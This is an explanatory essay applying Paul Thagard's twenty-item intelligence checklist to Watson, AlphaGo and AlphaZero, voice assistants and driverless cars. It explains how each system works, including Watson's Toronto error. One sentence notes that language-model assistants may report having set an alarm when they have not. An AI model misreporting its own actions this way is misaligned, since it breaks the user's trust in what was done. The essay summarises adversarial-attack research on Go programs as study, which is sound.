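# Paul Thagard's ratings of AI systems in Bots and Beasts

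## The checklist Thagard uses to rate machines

Paul Thagard, born in 1950, is a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Toronto (1977) and a master's degree in computer science from Michigan (1985) (Thagard, 2025). He has spent much of his career building computer models of human thinking, especially of how people choose between competing explanations. *Bots and Beasts* (Thagard, 2021) offers what he called the "first systematic comparison of intelligence across machines, humans, and other animals". The bots include both computer programs and robots, among them IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the game-playing program AlphaZero, virtual assistants such as Alexa, and self-driving cars. The beasts include octopuses, dogs, dolphins, bees and chimpanzees. According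 to Penguin Random House's description, Thagard rated them all against the same checklist of twenty characteristics of human intelligence. He found that every machine and animal fell far short of people, though he later withdrew the forecast about AI that he had based on this result.

The second chapter of *Bots and Beasts* describes outstanding people, and the third rates machines against that human standard. Using humans as the reference is common. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, observe that scientists and laypeople alike compare other systems with human cognition, and that researchers have often broadened the definition of cognition to make it less centred on humans. Thagard openly keeps humans as the reference. His standard is also high, since a machine could match an ordinary person at something and still look weak beside an outstanding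 one.

### Why not IQ

IQ, the familiar measure of human intelligence, compares a person's results on a set of mental tests with those of other people of the same age. Psychologists also speak of *g*, a general factor that they infer because people who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others. Thagard told the interviewer Richard Marshall, in *Brains to Social Sciences*, that IQ captures only "narrow linguistic-mathematical aspects of intelligence". In *Policy Recommendations*, an extract from the book's eighth chapter, he complains that it leaves out emotions and spatial navigation. He also objects there that the method behind the scores, looking for associations among measurable variables, shows which abilities go together but has discouraged psychologists from looking for what produces them. He adds that the focus on IQ has sometimes helped people who argue against racial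 equality.

The case against IQ is stronger for machines than for people. A person who excels at number series probably has a good vocabulary too, so a short test provides evidence about abilities it doesn't measure. That inference relies on correlations found in humans, which can't be assumed to hold in computers. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that excellent performance on one type of task, including an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad capacities beyond it. The paper also argues that a system that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence. A single number is therefore a poor guide, and an examiner has to assess many abilities separately.

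### What intelligent beings do, and how they do it

Thagard thinks that most concepts can't be defined by a list of conditions that every instance must meet. He instead characterises a concept by its standard examples, its typical features and the explanations it supports. He told Marshall, for example, that the sciences typically collect evidence systematically, explain it by mechanisms, compare theories rigorously with their rivals, keep those theories simple and make cumulative progress, and that these traits together separate physics from astrology. For intelligence, the examples are outstanding people, twelve features describe what intelligent beings typically do, and eight mechanisms explain how they do it. On this approach, a machine can lack one of the features and still be intelligent, just as a science can lack one of the typical traits and still be a science.

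Thagard puts problem solving and learning first when he explains why animals and computers can count as intelligent. Problem solving is finding a way from one's current situation to the one wanted; his examples are chimpanzees that use tools to gather food and driverless cars that find their way around cities. Learning is doing better because of experience, as those cars can when they drive the same kind of route again. The features also include creating and decision making, which is choosing among options in light of one's goals, as a person does when weighing two job offers. In a later book, *AI Boom or Doom?*, Thagard (2026) writes that human creativity in art yields pieces that are novel, surprising and valuable. A new melody that people want to hear again would qualify, but a random string of notes would not, because it has no value, though it is novel and may be surprising.

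Thagard defines mechanisms as "combinations of connected parts whose interactions produce regular changes". His usual example is breathing, in which the windpipe, lungs, diaphragm and other parts interact to move oxygen from the air into the blood. The eight mechanisms on the checklist are mental processes that produce the features and, in people, run on brains. The illustrations below are everyday ones unless they are attributed to Thagard.

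An image is a mental representation that keeps something of how a thing looks, sounds or feels. A person uses one when picturing a sofa on its end to judge whether it will fit through a door. A concept is a mental representation of a kind of thing, such as *dog* or *debt*, and it lets a person recognize a new case as one of a familiar kind. Rules have an if-then form, such as "if the light is red, then stop." In the 1980s, programmers used thousands of such rules to build expert systems, which were programs that gave specialist advice. An analogy carries a pattern from a familiar case to a less familiar one, and Thagard gives a good example in his 2026 book. As a student at Cambridge, he heard of an Irish village so poor that its people survived by taking in each other's laundry, and it reminded him of philosophers who work only on puzzles set by other philosophers.

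In Thagard's own theory, an emotion is a pattern of firing in neurons across several brain areas. The pattern combines a representation of the present situation, an evaluation of that situation against the organism's goals, and signals from the body such as heart rate and hormone levels. Fear in a skidding car, for example, would combine the sight of the approaching wall, the wish to stay alive and a pounding heart. Language is the use of words and grammar to think and communicate. Thagard ties it to recursion, the ability to embed "thoughts about thoughts about thoughts", as in the sentence "She suspects that he knows that I lied". In his view, recursion lets people go beyond what they perceive and is what sets human intelligence apart. Intentional action is doing something because of a goal, which includes reaching for a glass of water but not a knee jerk. The last mechanism, consciousness,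 is experience itself, such as the felt pain that makes a person groan.

A feature is what a system does and a mechanism is how it does it, so a machine can share a feature with a person without sharing the mechanism. Thagard uses breathing as an example, and the heart-lung machine, which he does not discuss, illustrates the difference. During heart surgery, it puts oxygen into a patient's blood without using a lung or a diaphragm. It does this job very well but lacks nearly every part of the body's mechanism. Similarly, a computer may solve a problem that people solve by analogy or by picturing the situation, without using either method.

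Whether that second judgement should count is open to dispute. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) analyses intelligence as a disposition, a potential to do or think certain things, and rejects the idea that it is a mechanism. If it were a mechanism, any difference in causal organisation would make a different intelligence, yet artificial neural networks differ from humans and may still be intelligent. Thagard lists features as well as mechanisms, so he does not equate intelligence with its mechanisms. But eight of his twenty items are processes he takes from human thinking, and a machine that achieves human results through non-human processes can lose marks on them.

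### How to tell whether a nonhuman has a mental capacity

Some items on the checklist are easy to observe, such as whether a chimpanzee has got the food. Consciousness and emotion are harder to judge because an examiner has only behaviour and anatomy as evidence, and can easily attribute too much or too little. Thagard wants to avoid both the romantic view that every pet has a mind like a person's and the killjoy view that animals have no inner life. He therefore uses what he calls the Attribution Procedure, a general method for assigning mental states to nonhumans.

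The checklist relies on inference to the best explanation. One accepts that a creature has a mental state when that state explains the evidence better than the alternatives do. Thagard counts inferring other people's mental states as everyday explanatory reasoning, along with repairing a broken machine or making sense of a symptom. He distrusts the Bayesian version, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them, because the probabilities are rarely available and the calculations are too hard for people. His own theory, explanatory coherence, does not need probabilities. In the computer version, each hypothesis and each piece of evidence is a node in a network. A hypothesis and the evidence it explains support each other, while competing hypotheses suppress each other. The program adjusts the nodes until the network settles on the most coherent set of claims.

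In the interview with Marshall, Thagard gives four questions for testing any causal hypothesis, in medicine or in education:

1. What evidence does the hypothesis explain?
2. What evidence is hard to explain if the hypothesis is true?
3. What alternative hypotheses would explain the same evidence?
4. Do established mechanisms connect the proposed cause in detail with the thing it is supposed to explain?

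To attribute a mental state is to make a causal claim of this kind. For example, Thagard accepts that dogs can be jealous on the strength of several experiments. To illustrate with a hypothetical case, suppose a dog pushes in between its owner and another dog. Jealousy would explain the pushing, but less well if the dog pushed in just as hard when the owner was fussing over a book. The dog might instead want to play, be reacting to any excitement in the room, or have learned by simple association that pushing earns a pat. An experimenter can separate these explanations by varying what the owner attends to while keeping everything else the same. Dogs also have brain structures for emotion like those in humans, so a known mechanism could produce jealousy.

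Thagard's other verdicts combine evidence from behaviour and brains. We have good reason to think that other people are conscious because they describe their experiences and behave in ways that consciousness best explains. Birds and mammals behave similarly and have brain mechanisms like the ones that support consciousness in humans. Fish are trickier, he says, because their brains are so limited, though some of their behaviour suggests pain. There is "zero evidence" that bacteria are conscious, as they lack both the behaviour and any neural processing. He accepts that thought experiments and introspection can suggest hypotheses, but gives them no weight as grounds for accepting a hypothesis, which has to be tested.

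The third question matters most when the checklist is applied to a machine. A recorded voice may apologise for keeping callers waiting, but the recording fully explains the words, so there is no need to attribute regret. With a more capable program, the rival explanation is less obvious, and an examiner needs to know something about how the program works before accepting or rejecting that explanation. Behaviour that would be good evidence of feeling in a dog can be weak evidence in a system designed to imitate that behaviour.

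### The report cards

Thagard sets out his ratings as report cards, one for each machine or animal. He told Marshall that nonhuman animals and computers have "most of these features and mechanisms" and yet are "not nearly as intelligent as humans". In 2026, he wrote that he had given "low ratings" to all the leading AI systems on measures that included the eight mechanisms. These remarks are hard to reconcile unless the cards allow for degrees, so that a machine can have a little of a feature and get a low mark for it. However, "most" may also apply more to the animals than to the computers.

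In the preface and the interview, Thagard says that machines fall short of people in consciousness, emotion and creativity, but he gives no totals or weights. The pattern of marks on a card is more informative than a total, because adding the marks would treat the twenty items as equally important and independent of one another, and they are neither. Thagard singles out recursion as what makes the difference for humans. The mechanisms also produce the features, so one missing mechanism can lower the marks for several features, and a total would count the same lack more than once.

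A narrow system performs well in one kind of task but cannot carry the ability over to others, while general ability extends to new kinds of task. People have an advantage here that Thagard calls learning to learn, which means getting better at acquiring new skills. For example, somebody who has already learned two foreign languages usually picks up a third faster because they know how to study one. Narrowness can show up on a report card in two ways. A system may do well on one item and badly on the other nineteen, or it may earn its mark on a single item, such as problem solving, from only one sort of problem.

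A pocket calculator is narrow in both ways. Thagard does not rate it, and the marks here are only an illustration. Asked for 4,867 times 392, it returns 1,907,864, and it will get every such product right, which no person could promise to do. It therefore has a perfect record on problem solving, but only for arithmetic that somebody has already put into figures. It can't help work out how much paint a room needs until a person has measured the walls, allowed for the windows and decided what to multiply. It gets no marks for learning, because it does the millionth multiplication exactly as it did the first. It makes no decisions, because it has no goals to compare options against, and it creates nothing, because the keys pressed determine the answer.

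Of the mechanisms, the calculator comes closest to having rules. Its circuits carry out a fixed procedure that an engineer could write down as if-then steps, and a lenient examiner might give some credit for that. It has no image of a wall behind the figures and no concept of number that would connect the 4 on the display with four apples. It cannot draw an analogy between one sum and another, and its notation of digits and signs is far from a language. It does not act intentionally, because the goal belongs to the person pressing the keys, and nothing it does needs to be explained by emotion or consciousness. Making it a thousand times faster or giving it a hundred more digits would not change any of these marks.

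## How Watson, AlphaGo and AlphaZero were rated

An IBM team led by David Ferrucci built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which the host reads a clue phrased as a statement and contestants reply with a question. The first contestant to buzz gets to answer. A right answer earns money and a wrong one loses the same amount, so buzzing on every clue is risky. Ferrucci and colleagues, in *Building Watson* (2010), found that past winners typically answered 40 to 50% of the clues and got 85 to 95% of those right. Watson had to do about as well in roughly three seconds a clue. It had to work from stored text because, as *An affective computational model for machine consciousness* (2017) points out, it had no internet connection during the game. Forbus, in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, lists Wikipedia, reference works and volumes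 of literature among Watson's sources.

### How Watson answered a clue

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the method with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson first analysed the clue's grammar to determine what kind of answer was needed. Here, "he" indicates that the answer is a man, the one who received the pardon rather than the one who gave it.

Watson then searched its stored text using words from the clue. It collected names and titles from the results as candidate answers, often hundreds, without trying to narrow them down. The list would include both Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, the president who pardoned him.

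Watson then looked for evidence for each candidate and scored it in many ways. Suppose it found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counted shared words would give Ford and Nixon nearly the same mark, because both names appear with the right verb and date. Another scorer, which compared the grammatical structure of the sentence with that of the clue, would give Nixon a higher mark, because he is the one pardoned in both. Other scorers checked whether a candidate was the right type of thing, or whether the dates and places fitted.

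A statistical model combined all these scores into one estimate of the chance that a candidate was right. The team had fitted the model to old clues with known answers, so it gave more weight to scorers that had proved reliable on similar clues. Watson buzzed only if its best candidate's estimate was above a threshold. The threshold changed with the state of the game, because a player who is far behind has to take more risks.

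### The match and the Toronto error

In February 2011, Watson played two games, shown over three evenings, against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's most successful champions. Chorost gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Part of that margin came from Watson's speed on the buzzer. It received an electronic signal when buzzing opened and could respond in about eight milliseconds, so it usually buzzed first when all three players had an answer.

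Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game, when every contestant has to answer. The clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle of that war. Watson answered Toronto, but the correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

Ferrucci explained that Watson had learned to treat category titles as weak hints, because on *Jeopardy!* they often are. The clue did not include the words "U.S. city", there are towns called Toronto in the United States, and the Canadian Toronto has a team in baseball's American League. Although the answer was absurd, Watson's confidence estimate had worked as intended. It gave Toronto only 14% and Chicago 11%, figures on which it would never have buzzed, and it had bet just $947.

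Watson made an earlier error simply because it received the clues as text and could not hear the other players. Asked in which decade Oreo biscuits first appeared, Jennings wrongly answered "the 20s", and Watson then gave the same answer.

### Watson on the checklist

Thagard gave low ratings to Watson and the other leading AI systems in *Bots and Beasts*. In his 2026 book, he places Watson at the end of a timeline of symbolic AI, the tradition that tries to get intelligence from manipulating word-like symbols. He judges that no approach in that tradition came close to human-level intelligence. The item-by-item marks below come from applying his checklist to IBM's account of the system and are not his own.

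Watson earns its best mark for problem solving, though only for problems that have a short answer somewhere in a large body of text. Forbus describes its knowledge as broad but only moderately deep. It deserves some credit for learning, because it tuned its weights on old clues, but engineers chose the scorers and spent years improving them. Its decision making is stronger than one might expect, because it compared options and their likely payoffs whenever it buzzed or placed a bet, although IBM had supplied the goal. It created nothing that was novel, surprising and valuable.

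Among the mechanisms, Watson lacked images but had rules, which its programmers wrote to analyse grammar. It also had something like concepts, since it could classify a candidate answer as a city or a president, but the Toronto answer shows that it applied them loosely. A person who knows that the category is American cities rules Toronto out, but for Watson the mismatch only lowered one score among many. Watson had little that resembles analogy, and its play can be explained without emotion or consciousness. The most that can be said for intentional action is that its bets served a goal.

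Watson's language ability is harder to rate. It could parse clues with clauses inside other clauses, so it had some capacity for the recursion that Thagard thinks so important. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter nevertheless denied that it was thinking. In his view, reported in ASU News' *What does 'real' artificial intelligence look like?*, it merely searched, crunched numbers and matched patterns. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies in the same article with a point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that human thought is also made up of small, unintelligent parts. This rebuts any argument that relies only on the parts being simple, but it does not show that Watson's parts together produced understanding, and the Toronto error suggests that they often didn't.

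*An affective computational model for machine consciousness* credits Watson with elements of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, because it could tell good answers from doubtful ones. This ability is real, but the fitted statistical model fully explains it, so by Thagard's procedure there is no reason to infer that Watson experienced doubt.

### What became of Watson

After Watson won on a quiz show, IBM tried to turn it into a business, mainly in medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise on cancer treatment, then shelved it before it was ready for use with patients. In 2022, IBM sold much of its Watson health business to an investment firm. Since 2023, IBM has used the name watsonx for products built around language models.

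The medical work tested how far Watson's quiz skill would carry over. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one right answer, which many texts repeat, whereas a patient's notes are full of abbreviations and gaps, and doctors may disagree about the best treatment. The outcome fits Thagard's view that Watson was a narrow system, but it is weak evidence on its own because MD Anderson's project also suffered from poor management and a change of records software. IBM built a separate debating system, and the preface to *Bots and Beasts* gives the example of an IBM computer that won a debate about the costs and benefits of AI.

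### AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround territory and captures the opponent's stones by completely surrounding them. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to search them all, and until about 2015 programs could not beat professionals without a handicap. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, used neural networks to reduce the search.

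David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time. They improved this network by having it play against versions of itself, and trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to choose which moves to examine. It evaluated the resulting positions partly with the second network and partly by using a simpler program to play the game quickly to the end.

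In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one in Seoul. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game, which professionals would hardly ever play. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human choosing it at about one in 10,000, but the move turned out to be strong. In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move, after which AlphaGo played badly and lost.

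AlphaGo needed an enormous amount of practice. Forbus puts its exposure to Go, in human terms, at about 6,800 years of life.

### How AlphaZero chose its moves

Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaZero did not learn from human games. It also dropped AlphaGo's hand-designed descriptions of Go positions and its quick play-outs, and used one network instead of two. An intermediate program, AlphaGo Zero, had already made most of these changes for Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver and colleagues (2018) applied the simplified design to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board.

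The network takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move, which shows how promising the move looks, and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates the result, with −1 a loss and +1 a win. AlphaZero then explores possible continuations by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in the search, it tries the move with the highest score under a rule that can be written in simplified form as:

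score = Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move, and P is the probability the network gives the move. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and N is the total number of times it has tried any move from the position. The constant c sets how strongly the rule favours moves that the search has tried less often.

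Suppose there are only two moves, a safe one and a sacrifice, c is 1, and the search has made 100 tries. The safe move has a probability of 0.8, 91 tries and an average value of 0.15, so its score is 0.15 + 0.8 × 10 ÷ 92, or about 0.24. The sacrifice has a probability of 0.2, nine tries and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.2 × 10 ÷ 10, or 0.30. The search therefore tries the sacrifice next, even though it has done worse so far. If the new position gets a value of +0.9, the sacrifice's average rises to 0.18 and its score to about 0.36, so the search tries it again. If the value is −0.9, the average falls to zero and the score to 0.18, so the search goes back to the safe move. When time is up, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

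The same search produces the training material. AlphaZero starts with random network settings and plays against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to bring its values closer to the actual result and its probabilities closer to the share of tries that the search gave each move. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, each round trains the network on play slightly better than its own.

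AlphaZero's self-training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. *Synthetic Expertise* (2022) contrasts AlphaZero's few hours of self-training with the many person-years of engineering that went into Watson. The comparison is fair as a measure of engineers' working time, but it overstates how quickly AlphaZero learned, because thousands of specialised chips were playing at once. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million games.

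In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional programs, which relied on an evaluation formula that experts had refined by hand. In a first match of 100 games in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, but critics objected to the playing conditions, and the Chessprogramming wiki notes that AlphaZero may have had better hardware. DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match, in which it reports 155 wins and six losses for AlphaZero, with three hours per game for each side and Stockfish on the same type of processors as in the computer world championship (DeepMind, 2018). The other 839 games were draws, for a score of 574.5 to 425.5. According to McGourty (2018), AlphaZero also won with only a tenth of the thinking time.

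### AlphaZero on the checklist

AlphaZero also got a low rating from Thagard. As with Watson, the marks for single items here come from applying his checklist.

AlphaZero does better than Watson on several features. It solves problems at a superhuman level within its games, and it learned almost everything it uses there by itself. It is also arguably creative. AlphaGo's 37th move was new to professionals, surprised them and helped to win the game, so it meets the three conditions that Thagard later gave for human creativity in art. Chess commentators also saw insight and intuition in how readily AlphaZero gave up pieces. Conscious Entities' *Is the latest version of AlphaZero showing signs of human style intuition* (2018) replies that the program combined much the same algorithms as its predecessors and was no more human in nature. But that objection concerns the program's mechanism, whereas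 creating is a feature. The better reason for a low mark on creating is that AlphaZero could create only moves.

AlphaZero lacks most of the mechanisms. It has no language and can't explain its moves. Its programmers gave it the rules of the game, but it doesn't reason with if-then rules of strategy. It can't draw an analogy between chess and shogi, which chess players do quickly when they take up shogi. Emotion is slightly less clear-cut, because the network's value estimate evaluates a situation against a goal, which is one part of an emotion in Thagard's theory. But AlphaZero lacks the bodily signals, and its play can be explained without feeling or consciousness. The rating for concepts depends on what is inside the network.

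### Does AlphaZero have concepts?

Two studies published after *Bots and Beasts* looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, started with ideas that human players use, such as king safety or material balance. They recorded the network's activity for a large set of positions and tested whether a simple formula could predict each idea from that activity. It could for many of the ideas, and the predictions improved as the network trained. Nobody had told AlphaZero about king safety, but the result shows only that the information is in the network. AlphaZero might make little use of it when choosing a move.

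Lisa Schut and colleagues went further in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) by looking for concepts that people did not already have. They looked for patterns of network activity that distinguished lines of play AlphaZero's search preferred from lines it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was both teachable and new. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the pattern, then checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They counted a pattern as new if the network's activity on human games did not already account for it.

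Four top grandmasters then solved a set of chess puzzles based on the surviving patterns, saw AlphaZero's moves for them, and solved new puzzles with the same patterns. All four did better on the last set than on the first. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from learning to expect strange moves. The results from teaching the weaker network are firmer evidence, because the researchers could check them on many more positions.

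Together, the studies make a very low mark for AlphaZero's concepts hard to defend. Its patterns sort chess positions into kinds, as concepts in Thagard's sense do, and people seem able to learn at least some of them. But they lack a human concept's links to words, explanations and the rest of life. A grandmaster who understands a weak king can also explain it to a child or use it as a metaphor in a speech. So a middling mark, for chess only, seems about right.

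### How far AlphaZero's skill carries over

Go programs that learned by AlphaZero's method had a surprising weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues studied KataGo, a freely available program that trains by self-play in much the same way. They trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at a superhuman level, though amateurs could beat it easily. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

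The weakness is also relevant to concepts. Go players learn early to judge whether a group of stones can survive, and KataGo does this superbly in ordinary positions. But when the group forms a ring, which seldom happens in normal play, KataGo makes a mistake that a club player would notice. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three fixes: training on examples of the trap, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 78 to 91% of games, mostly with variations on the ring. These experiments did not use AlphaZero, which DeepMind has never released, but the attack also worked on other programs of the same family.

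A network trained on one game hardly carries over to another. TechTalks' *The problem with anthropomorphizing artificial intelligence* (2019) points out that a network trained on chess is no use for Go and has to start again from scratch. The training method does carry over, which is why *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) calls AlphaZero "potentially generalizable", though still a long way from general intelligence.

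Researchers disagree about how much of that generality the designers built in. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as learning without any knowledge of a game except its rules, and call its search general-purpose. Forbus calls the search hand-built and optimised for such games. Both descriptions are accurate, because the search suits any two-player game with fixed rules and no hidden information, such as chess, shogi or Go, but would not help answer a *Jeopardy!* clue. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that AI researchers should welcome built-in machinery instead of making every system relearn everything.

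DeepMind later applied the method beyond board games by turning other problems into games. AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers as a game for one player. For four-by-four grids, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a method with 47 multiplications, down from the previous best of 49. AlphaProof (2024) combined AlphaZero's training method with a language model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Each move is a step in the proof, and the player wins if the checker accepts the proof. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and a companion program solved a fourth. Their combined score was high enough for a silver medal, although people had first translated the problems into Lean and some solutions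 took up to three days.

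## How virtual assistants and self-driving cars were rated

A virtual assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests through a phone or speaker. Apple released Siri in 2011, followed by Amazon's Alexa in 2014 and Google Assistant in 2016. Unlike Watson, which had to answer one kind of clue, these assistants had to handle whatever people asked, from cooking times to jokes.

### How an assistant handled a request around 2020

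The three assistants worked in much the same way. With Alexa, for example, a small program on the speaker monitors the sound in the room for the word "Alexa". When someone asks, "Alexa, will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?", the program detects the word and the speaker sends the rest of the question to Amazon's data centres, which do most of the remaining processing.

Speech recognition software first turns the recording into text. "Leeds" and "leads" sound the same, so the software also estimates how likely each sequence of words is, and "rain in Leeds tomorrow" is much more likely than "rain in leads tomorrow".

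A classifier then assigns the text to one of a fixed list of request types, which developers call intents, such as playing a song, setting a timer or giving a weather forecast. The classifier has learned from many sample phrases, and here it gives the forecast by far the highest probability. Another program fills in the details a forecast needs, labeling "Leeds" as the place and "tomorrow" as the date. If the request had not included a place, Alexa would have used the owner's address.

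Alexa sends the place and date to a weather service, which returns a few figures, such as a 70% chance of rain. Alexa inserts these figures into a sentence template, and a speech synthesiser reads the result aloud.

Nothing in this process connects rain with getting wet. A person who is asked whether it would be a mistake to wear suede shoes in Leeds tomorrow thinks of the weather at once. A virtual assistant in 2020 might well have searched the web for suede shoes, because no developer had listed that question as a way of asking for a forecast.

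### Assistants on the checklist

Thagard's low ratings covered the assistants too, though the marks for single items are again not his own.

The assistants' language ability was weaker than it sounded. In an example from Speech Technology's *Does Your Intelligent Assistant Really Understand You*, Siri answered "What does Siri mean" by saying that it was just the name it got with the job. When asked whether "Siri" had any particular meaning, it offered a web search. Somebody had written the joke in advance and stored it with the expected question, so Siri didn't give it when the wording changed slightly.

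The research firm Cognilytica tested the assistants more systematically. In 2018, according to TechTarget's *Full benefits of voice assistant tech yet to be realized*, Alexa answered 25% of the questions adequately, Google's assistant 23%, Microsoft's Cortana 12% and Siri 11%. The assistants did much better a year later, but Mind Matters' *Alexa Really Does Not Understand Us* (2019) reports that only 35% of responses were adequate. That test had 120 questions in 12 categories, and Cognilytica's Ron Schmelzer thought an elementary school child should be able to handle them. The questions tested reasoning more than everyday errands, so the scores don't show how often the assistants fail at tasks like setting a timer.

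Thagard later described understanding as a matter of degree. Understanding something means connecting it coherently with what one already knows, applying it in new situations, generalising about it, thinking deeply about it and communicating it to others. The assistants of 2020 could communicate a weather forecast but do little else on this list. They could not use the forecast to answer a question about shoes, a picnic or a leaking roof unless a developer had foreseen the question. A low mark for understanding therefore seems fair, even if consciousness is not required.

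Emotion is easier to judge. In 2019, Amazon let developers choose an excited or disappointed voice for Alexa, so that it could sound disappointed when a player got a quiz answer wrong. The developer's setting fully explains the tone, so Alexa's mark for emotion is zero or close to it.

The assistants score a little higher for learning, because Alexa could use customers' rewordings of failed requests to correct how it handled similar ones. Their concepts were mostly labels such as "city" and "date", and they had nothing resembling analogy. They solved many small problems for their owners, but only of kinds that developers had anticipated.

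### Assistants rebuilt on language models

In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (2019), Knight reported that Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose work helped make virtual assistants possible, believed existing techniques could not make Siri or Alexa truly smart. Katz was right that the fixed lists of intents could not do this, but the remedy turned out to be a far larger version of the neural networks already in use.

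In 2025, Amazon began giving American customers access to Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on language models, and it opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Google began replacing Google Assistant with its Gemini models on home speakers in October 2025. Apple postponed its improved Siri in 2025, then announced in January 2026 that it would base its own new models on Gemini.

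These assistants still turn speech into text and call outside services, but a language model now handles the steps in between. It receives the request, the recent conversation and descriptions of the services it can use. When the owner says, "If it's going to rain on my walk to the station tomorrow, wake me twenty minutes early," the model can look up the departure time in a calendar, request a forecast for that hour and change the alarm if rain is expected. The model writes each call and uses the result to choose the next step, so developers don't have to write an intent for this particular request.

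This raises several marks, language most of all, because the model can follow nested clauses and usually understands unusual wording. Understanding rises too, since the assistant now connects the suede shoes with the weather forecast. The new assistants can also explain a concept, draw an analogy and make up a bedtime story, so concepts, analogies and creating all deserve higher marks. Reliability is a separate matter, because a language model can call the wrong service or report that it has set an alarm when it hasn't. The old templates were less prone to such errors.

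The rating for emotion hardly changes for new assistants. They can respond to bad news with well-chosen words, but they have learned from a vast amount of text in which people console one another, which explains the words without any need for feeling. Thagard thinks current language models lack emotions and consciousness but can understand without them.

### How a self-driving car gets through a street

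A driverless car might be on a narrow street with a delivery van parked ahead on the right. A cyclist a little in front of the car is riding towards the van.

A self-driving car first has to detect what is around it. Cameras show colours and shapes, and radar measures how fast things are moving. Lidar, usually a spinning device on the roof, sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distances. A speaker in the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *Representations vs Algorithms* says that accurate, lightweight sensors such as lidar have contributed more to progress in robotics than satellite positioning or small electronics have. Neural networks sort the sensor readings into objects and label each one, for example as a van or a cyclist.

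The car also needs an accurate position. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, enough to show the car on the pavement when it is on the road. Many driverless cars therefore compare their lidar readings with a detailed stored map. They can also track their movement by matching features from one scan to the next. Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology used this method to map several miles of ground with errors of less than a metre.

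The software next predicts what the cyclist will do. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 that they will swing out to pass the van rather than stop behind it. The planner then compares the penalties for possible paths. Say waiting behind the cyclist carries a penalty of 5 points for lost time, and coming dangerously close to them carries a penalty of 10,000. Overtaking now has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 10,000, or 7,000, so the car waits. Once the cyclist has passed the van and moved back in, the probability of a sudden swing may fall to 0.0001. The expected penalty for overtaking is then 1, so the car overtakes. Real planners consider many more paths and penalties, but they make the same kind of comparison.

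Finally, a controller turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the plan changes almost immediately if a cyclist wobbles. Some companies now train one large network to do several of these jobs together, and Tesla's handles most of the steps from camera images to steering.

### Self-driving cars on the checklist

Self-driving cars also got a low rating. At the time, few members of the public could ride in a driverless car, and the technology had delivered much less than promised. In his 2026 book, Thagard jokes that Elon Musk announces every year that self-driving Teslas are a year away.

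Self-driving cars do well where the other machines do worst, at perceiving and acting in a physical world that programmers haven't simplified. A car has to act in time on noisy sensor readings, and it can't see behind a van. AlphaZero receives the exact position of every piece, and its opponent waits for it to move. A virtual assistant can turn on a lamp, but it doesn't move around or observe the effects of its actions.

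The car also plans and makes decisions, as the cyclist example shows. It has concepts such as *pedestrian* and *red light*, at least in that it sorts new cases into kinds and treats each kind differently. Its changing model of the street preserves the layout of what the sensors detect, so it comes closer to what Thagard calls images than anything in Watson does. Its braking serves a goal, which earns it some credit for intentional action, although the passenger chooses the destination.

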